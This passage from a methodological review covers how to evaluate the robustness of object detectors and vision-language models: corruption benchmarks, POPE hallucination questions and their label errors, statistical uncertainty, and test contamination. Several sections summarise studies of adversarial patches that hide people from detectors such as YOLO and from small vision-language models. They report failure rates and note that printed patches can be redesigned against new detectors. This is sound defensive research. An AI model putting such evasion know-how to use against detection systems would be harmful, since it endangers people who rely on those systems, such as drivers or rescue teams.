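In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv10 on val2017. They centered a square patch on about half of the people, making its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. Such a patch would cover about 9 percent of a box 60 pixels wide and 160 pixels tall. They also put copies at random places in some images.

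Any patch hides part of the person, so plain grey patches served as a control. They lowered average precision (AP) for people from 59 on clean images to 52. In the simplest version of the experiment, adversarial patches lowered it by another 10 points on average and 16 at most. Covering people up therefore accounted for about 7 of the 17 points lost on average. But half of the people had no patch, so AP understates the effect on those who did.

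Bayer and colleagues then retrained the detector on images with the patches, computed new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated this for five rounds. The score on clean images stayed at 58 or 59, whereas training against bounded perturbations caused large losses. But retraining only partly restored the score under new patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set helped, since a detector trained only on the latest ones could become vulnerable to earlier ones again.

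The patches also lowered the average score of 21 other YOLO detectors, which had no such training. Second-round patches lowered their scores more than first-round patches did, but later rounds showed no steady trend. Bayer and colleagues advise caution because they tested only the detection of people and computed the patches on a different dataset, and because other settings could produce stronger patches.

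*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compares six detectors with five small vision-language models, using a separate adversarial patch computed for each model. Every image shows one person, and the paper counts a failure only if the model still found that person behind a grey patch. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Type | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
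|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| YOLO-World | detector | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

Detectors and vision-language models overlap widely in robustness, so replacing one with the other doesn't necessarily make a system safer. The kind of failure can also change with the scene. On street images from the Waymo driving dataset, InternVL3 misplaced boxes (29.5 percent) more often than it omitted them (4.6 percent).

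Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because a program cannot tell from a well-formed box that anything is wrong. Vinaykumar and Kamasani argue the opposite for drone searches, where an operator can see that a box is in the wrong place but not that one is missing. Which error is more dangerous depends on who receives the output and whether they already know that someone is there. A robot told to follow a person can detect a missing box because there should always be one, but a rescue team searching hillsides does not know whether there is anyone to find.

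### How realistic the threats are

To use a bounded perturbation, an attacker has to alter the image file after the camera takes the picture. That is plausible for photographs that people upload to a website, but much less so for images from a camera inside a car. The white-box tests also give the attacker full knowledge of the model. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors when they shared a backbone, so a company that builds on a public backbone gives attackers a useful part of that knowledge.

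An attacker can use a patch without access to the camera, but both patch studies added patches to the images by computer. They varied rotation and colour or brightness during the search to imitate real conditions, but this does not fully reproduce conditions such as a creased shirt photographed from across a street. *A Unified Evaluation Framework* includes a small real-world check using 41 photographs of people wearing shirts printed with patches that other researchers had designed against older detectors. All 11 models still found at least 95 percent of these people. When Liang and colleagues added new patches to the same photographs, YOLO11s missed everyone it had found behind the grey patch. A printed patch may therefore stop working when the detector changes, but an attacker who knows the new detector could make another, if it still works when printed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses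 on Object Detectors* (2025) tests defences in both digital and physical scenes, and against attacks adapted to each defence. It also finds that a defence's accuracy in locating the patch is an inadequate measure of how well it protects the detector.

Weak attacks are a bigger problem for claims of robustness than for claims of vulnerability. The fall from 69.1 to 5.9 AP in the test by Xie and colleagues shows that Faster R-CNN was vulnerable, whether or not a stronger attack existed. MiniCPM-V's failure rate of 9.2 percent is harder to interpret. The attack on the vision-language models is designed to stop them from starting a box. The three models that write their boxes as free text almost always produced one anyway, and they failed on only 9 to 20 percent of images, compared with 55 and 58 percent for the other two. These three may be more robust, or the attack may be aimed at the wrong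 part of their output. An attack designed to move the box instead of suppressing it would help distinguish these explanations.

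## Choosing the test images

The full COCO-C test has 375,000 images, and COCO-Degradation has 1,475,000. A detector that processes 50 images per second needs about two hours for the first set and eight for the second. A vision-language model that takes two seconds per image needs almost nine days for the first and 34 for the second. Adversarial attacks take even longer, because an attack with 20 steps runs the model at least 20 times on every image. Researchers therefore often test on less than the full set, and what they leave out affects what the score means.

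### Cheaper versions of the full test

| Design | Pictures per model | Photographs per corruption and level | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 375,000 | 5,000 | computing time |
| One severity level | 75,000 | 5,000 | how the score changes with strength |
| 500 photographs, every combination | 37,500 | 500 | rare categories and small differences |
| One corruption per photograph, five levels | 25,000 | about 333 | reliable scores for single corruptions |
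| One random corruption and level per photograph | 5,000 | about 67 | reliable scores for single corruptions or levels |

In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) assigned 18 corruptions to the COCO validation images in rotation. The first corruption goes to images 1, 19, 37 and so on, and the second to images 2, 20, 38 and so on. Each image keeps its corruption at all five levels, so a lower score at a higher level can't come from a change of photographs. This produces 25,000 corrupted images, whereas applying every corruption to every image at every level would produce 450,000.

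*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* credits this scheme to Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), but their paper, *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, randomly assigns each image one of 15 corruptions, applied at levels 1, 3 and 5. They also use 45,000 images, so each corruption still has about 3,000 at each level.

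Dividing 5,000 images among 18 corruptions leaves about 278 photographs for each. These contain roughly 2,000 labelled objects, an average of 26 per category, though some categories have fewer. Each corruption is also applied to different photographs, so a corruption can look harmful because its photographs are difficult. Comparing the score on each group with the score on the uncorrupted versions of the same photographs removes much of that problem.

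A single AP computed over the mixture also differs from mPC, because AP ranks the boxes from all images together. Suppose a detector finds all four dogs in the foggy photographs with a confidence of 0.9 and draws no false boxes, for an AP50 of 1. In the noisy photographs it draws three false boxes with a confidence of 0.95 and finds two of four dogs with a confidence of 0.5, for an AP50 of 0.2. The average of the two is 0.6. If all the boxes go into one list, the three false boxes rank above every correct one and AP50 is 0.5.

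*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports a mixed-corruption rotation test and separate results for each corruption. In the mixed test, the performance of all four detectors declines steadily as severity rises. The separate results for one of them, YOLOv10-m, show that the size of the drop varies widely between corruptions, which the mixed score does not show.

Testing at a single severity level, as DetecBench does, can give a result close to the average across all levels. On COCO-C, YOLO-World scores 18.7 at level 3 alone, close to its full mPC of 19.1. This is only one detector, and the agreement may not hold for individual corruptions, whose levels are unevenly spaced. Two detectors that tie at level 3 could also differ widely at level 5.

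The fastest design to run is in *Cal-DETR* (2023), whose CorCOCO set gives each image a random corruption at a random severity, so testing takes no longer than on clean images. Another group can reproduce the test only with the same random draw, so the corrupted images or the list of assignments should be public.

Rotation is probably good enough for ranking detectors by overall robustness, since every detector sees the same images. For studying a single corruption, such as fog, dropping severity levels is better than dropping images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* recommends that every study state how it selected its images, whichever design it uses.

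### POPE: 500 images with several objects

Some subsets include only images with certain content. Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that are not in a picture. To measure this, Li, Du and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). POPE uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO validation images, chosen at random from those with more than three labelled objects (at least three, according to a later study). They used only part of the validation set because they had limited computing power.

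POPE has six questions for each image, three about objects in its labels and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen at random, by how common they are in the dataset ("popular"), or by how often they appear with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). The adversarial version involves no attack on the image. InstructBLIP, the best of five models tested, answered 88.7 percent of the questions correctly in the random version, 81.4 percent in the popular one and 74.4 percent in the adversarial one. The photographs and the questions about present objects were the same each time, so the choice of absent objects alone lowered the score by 14 points.

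POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, for an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT did this in two of the versions and got that score. An F1 in the sixties on POPE can therefore mean that the model answers "yes" whatever the picture shows.

Each version has 3,000 questions. As *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes, POPE also covers 500 images from each of two other datasets, for 27,000 questions in total. Some of these are duplicates, because the three versions for each dataset repeat the same 1,500 questions about present objects.

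POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 COCO images that POPE uses, with two people agreeing on each answer. Among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3 percent had the wrong answer and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. Among those whose official answer was "no", the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 percent. Typical errors were a scooter labelled "motorcycle" and people behind glass whom the annotators had missed. One ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

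The high error rate for "yes" is surprising, because the recount of val2017 described earlier found only 254 boxes with the wrong category. This may be partly because POPE asks about categories instead of boxes. If annotators correctly boxed twelve people in an image but labelled a scooter "motorcycle", only one of the 13 boxes is wrong, but one of the two possible "yes" answers is wrong too.

Correcting the answers changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. The table shows five of them, ranked by average F1 over the three versions.

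| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | Rank, original labels | Rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 11 | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

The models that rose answer "yes" less often. Under the original labels, they lost marks for correctly answering that a scooter was not a motorcycle, while models that answered "yes" too often gained marks.

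Label errors matter more as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers easy questions after a single look at the picture. On POPE, 234 of these quick answers were marked wrong under the original labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real mistakes. Correcting the labels doesn't make POPE harder, though, and many models already answer more than 90 percent of both kinds of question correctly.

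### Filters change what a score describes

POPE's results cover only pictures with several labelled objects, and a model might do better or worse on others. Every filter used to choose images limits the results in this way. Suppose fog makes a detector miss 50 percent of the small objects and 10 percent of the large objects that it finds in clear images. If 40 percent of those objects are small, the overall loss is 26 percent. With the same detector and fog, removing small objects from the test reduces the loss to 10 percent, while choosing crowded scenes in which 60 percent are small raises it to 34 percent.

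Filtering images by one property usually changes others too. For example, requiring many objects brings in smaller objects and more street and kitchen scenes, and requiring a dog brings in more sofas, parks and people. Filtering by the number of labels can also exclude images because annotators overlooked objects in them.

Filtering by category also affects AP, which averages over categories. COCO's software leaves out any category without labelled objects, so AP on a small subset with no toasters is averaged over 79 categories instead of 80. If toasters are harder to detect than the average category, leaving them out raises the score.

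Even with a fixed set of images, researchers have to decide how to weight them. If a detector finds the only object in one photograph and 10 of 19 in another, it has found 55 percent of the objects, but its average per photograph is 76 percent. The first figure mostly reflects the crowded photograph, which contains 19 of the 20 objects.

### Counting only what a model first got right

Attack studies often leave out images that the model already gets wrong, since an attack can't cause an error that is already there. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) do this for image classifiers. They limit the total change to an image and test how well an attack works when the change to each pixel value is also limited. For each classifier, they use the same initially correct images with and without this second limit, so that the comparison is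 fair.

Comparing two classifiers this way is harder, because each has its own set of images that it initially classifies correctly. The weaker one's set probably contains mostly easy images. In the following made-up example, two models classify the same 1,000 images, and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 600 |
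| Right before, wrong after | 360 | 210 |
| Attack success among the model's own correct images | 40% | 35% |
| Right after the attack, out of all 1,000 | 54% | 39% |
| Attack success on the 580 images both first got right | 30% | 34% |

Model A gives more correct answers than model B under attack, and it also does better on the images that both models first got right. Model B is still more robust by the usual attack success rate, because model A's rate is raised by 320 harder images that model B could not recognise even before the attack.

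Keeping only the images in which a detector finds every object can also skew the test set toward simple scenes. Suppose a detector finds each object with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. It finds every object in 64 percent of the images with two objects, 33 percent of those with five and 11 percent of those with ten. With a better detector, more of the crowded scenes would stay in the test set.

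To avoid these problems, researchers can choose the images before running any model and publish the list of image numbers. For each model, they can then report the attack's success rate on the images the model initially got right and the model's accuracy under attack on all images. Detection studies can do the same with a list of objects if they also fix the confidence threshold and the IoU needed for a match. It is also useful to compare models on the images that all of them initially got right, but this set shrinks and gets easier with every model added.

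In one of their tests, Shirian and colleagues repeat an attack only on images where a more restricted version had already succeeded. They present the resulting success rate as a diagnostic for those images instead of a rate for the whole dataset.

### How much a score varies by chance

A different random sample of photographs would give a slightly different score. For a success rate p measured on n independent images, the standard error is

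SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95 percent of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true rate. The error is largest at a rate of 50 percent:

| Images | Standard error | 95% range around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 49% to 51% |

In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) reports success rates of 94 to 96 percent for an attack on an image-captioning model, tested on 50 COCO images. If an attack succeeds on 47 of 50 images, or 94 percent, its true success rate could plausibly be between 84 and 98 percent. That is enough to show that the attack usually works on such images, but not to rank it against an attack with a 90 percent success rate.

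Another reason to publish the list of test images is that two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images. Suppose model A is right on 300 of 500 images and model B on 275, a difference of 5 points. If each model were tested on a separate sample, the standard error of that difference would be 3.1 points, so chance could explain it. When both models are tested on the same images, the difference depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If A alone is right on 45 images and B alone on 20, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

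The formula assumes independent results, but objects in the same photograph share its lighting, blur and clutter, so a detector often misses several of them together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all the objects in an image are found or missed together. With m objects per image, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

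For COCO's 7.7 objects per image and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 6.7 × 0.3 = 3.0. A test on 500 images then has 3,850 objects but is only as informative as about 1,280 independent ones, and the standard error at 50 percent is 1.4 points instead of 0.8. The 0.3 is illustrative, and the true value will depend on the detector and the corruption. The number of objects also varies between images, which usually makes the loss of information larger.

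POPE has the same problem because there are six questions about each photograph. At the same correlation, its 3,000 questions are equivalent to 1,200 independent ones, and an accuracy of 90 percent has a standard error of 0.9 points. The top 11 models in the original ranking by Neuhaus and Hein are within 1.3 points of F1 of each other. Comparisons between the models are more precise because they were tested on the same images, but some of the order could still change with another set of 500 photographs.

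Corrupted copies don't add new photographs to the test set. Applying 75 combinations of corruption and severity to 500 photographs makes 37,500 images, but if the 500 happen to be easy, all 75 scores will tend to be too high.

### An interval for AP

AP has no such simple formula, because each box's effect depends on its rank among the boxes from all the other images. Researchers can estimate its uncertainty with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing one:

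1. Draw 5,000 photographs at random from the 5,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute AP from the saved boxes and labels, treating repeated photographs as separate images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The detector doesn't have to run again. It often fails on several objects in the same photograph, and sampling whole photographs accounts for this, whereas sampling individual objects would make the interval too narrow.

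The two photographs of dogs from the first worked example illustrate the resampling. AP50 is 0.667 for the park photograph alone, 0.5 for the pavement photograph alone and 0.688 for both together. Drawing two photographs with replacement has four equally likely outcomes: the park twice, the pavement twice, or one of each in either order. The resampled scores are therefore 0.667, 0.5, 0.688 and 0.688. Two photographs are far too few for a useful interval, but the calculation is the same with 5,000.

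When resampling for a corruption test, the researcher should keep each photograph together with all its corrupted copies and recompute mPC and rPC for every draw. To compare two detectors, the researcher should use the same draws for both and compute an interval for the difference between their scores. In a rotation test, the researcher should preferably resample separately within each corruption's group, so that each corruption keeps its share of the sample.

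The resulting interval measures only the uncertainty from the choice of photographs, not from wrong labels or from retraining the detector. Rare categories make it less reliable, because a few repeated or missing photographs can change their AP a great deal. Published error bars may measure something else. Harakeh and Waslander, for example, treat the 80 categories as the sample, so their error bars show how much results differ between categories, not how much they would change with new photographs.

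### Images the model has already seen

All these calculations assume that the test images are new to the model. This is often doubtful for COCO, because its photographs, labels and captions are common training data. Li and colleagues point out that the instruction data for the vision-language models they tested came mostly from COCO. Training on COCO can also cause errors. About half of the nonexistent objects that four of the models described were among COCO's ten most common, which suggests that the models had learned which objects usually appear in COCO pictures.

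Validation images may not be new to a model, because at least 35,504 of the 40,504 images in the 2014 validation set are also in the 2017 training set. For a model trained on the 2017 set, almost nine in ten of the images in a test drawn from the 2014 validation set may therefore be training images.

Test images may be called "unseen" because they weren't used to compute the attack, even if the model was trained on the dataset they come from. Parekh computed the attack on photographs from another site and then tested it on 50 "unseen" COCO images, but the captioning model had been trained on COCO.

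A model can also learn the style of a test without seeing its images. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on about 160,000 yes-or-no questions about COCO images with at least three objects and testing it on POPE. The paper treats the higher accuracy as a reduction in invented objects, but some of the gain could come from practice with this type of question and with COCO's labelling habits, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle. The method also improved POPE accuracy with training data from RefCOCO, a set of phrases describing objects in pictures. However, RefCOCO also uses COCO photographs, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to other images.

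Contamination can raise or lower a robustness score. Suppose a detector would score 50 AP on new clean images and 30 on corrupted ones, an rPC of 60 percent. If having seen the photographs in training adds 5 points on the clean images only, rPC falls to 55 percent. If it adds 5 points on the corrupted images too, rPC rises to 64 percent. rPC alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has seen the photographs.

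A milder form of the problem affects detectors that never trained on the test images. Oksuz and colleagues note that because COCO's test labels are private, researchers report robustness on small validation sets, and some also use those images to choose their settings. Those settings are then partly tuned to the test images. Oksuz and colleagues therefore took their 45,000 test images from Objects365 and kept COCO's validation set for tuning. This introduces a natural distribution shift, so researchers have to measure the effect of a corruption against the uncorrupted Objects365 images, not COCO. Using Objects365 also helps less with newer detectors that trained on it too, such as the one built on DINOv3.

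The most direct check is to photograph new scenes, label them by COCO's rules and keep them private. If one model's score drops much more than the others' from val2017 to the new images, that model has probably benefited from familiarity with COCO. A drop shared by all the models would be harder to interpret, because the new scenes might be more difficult.
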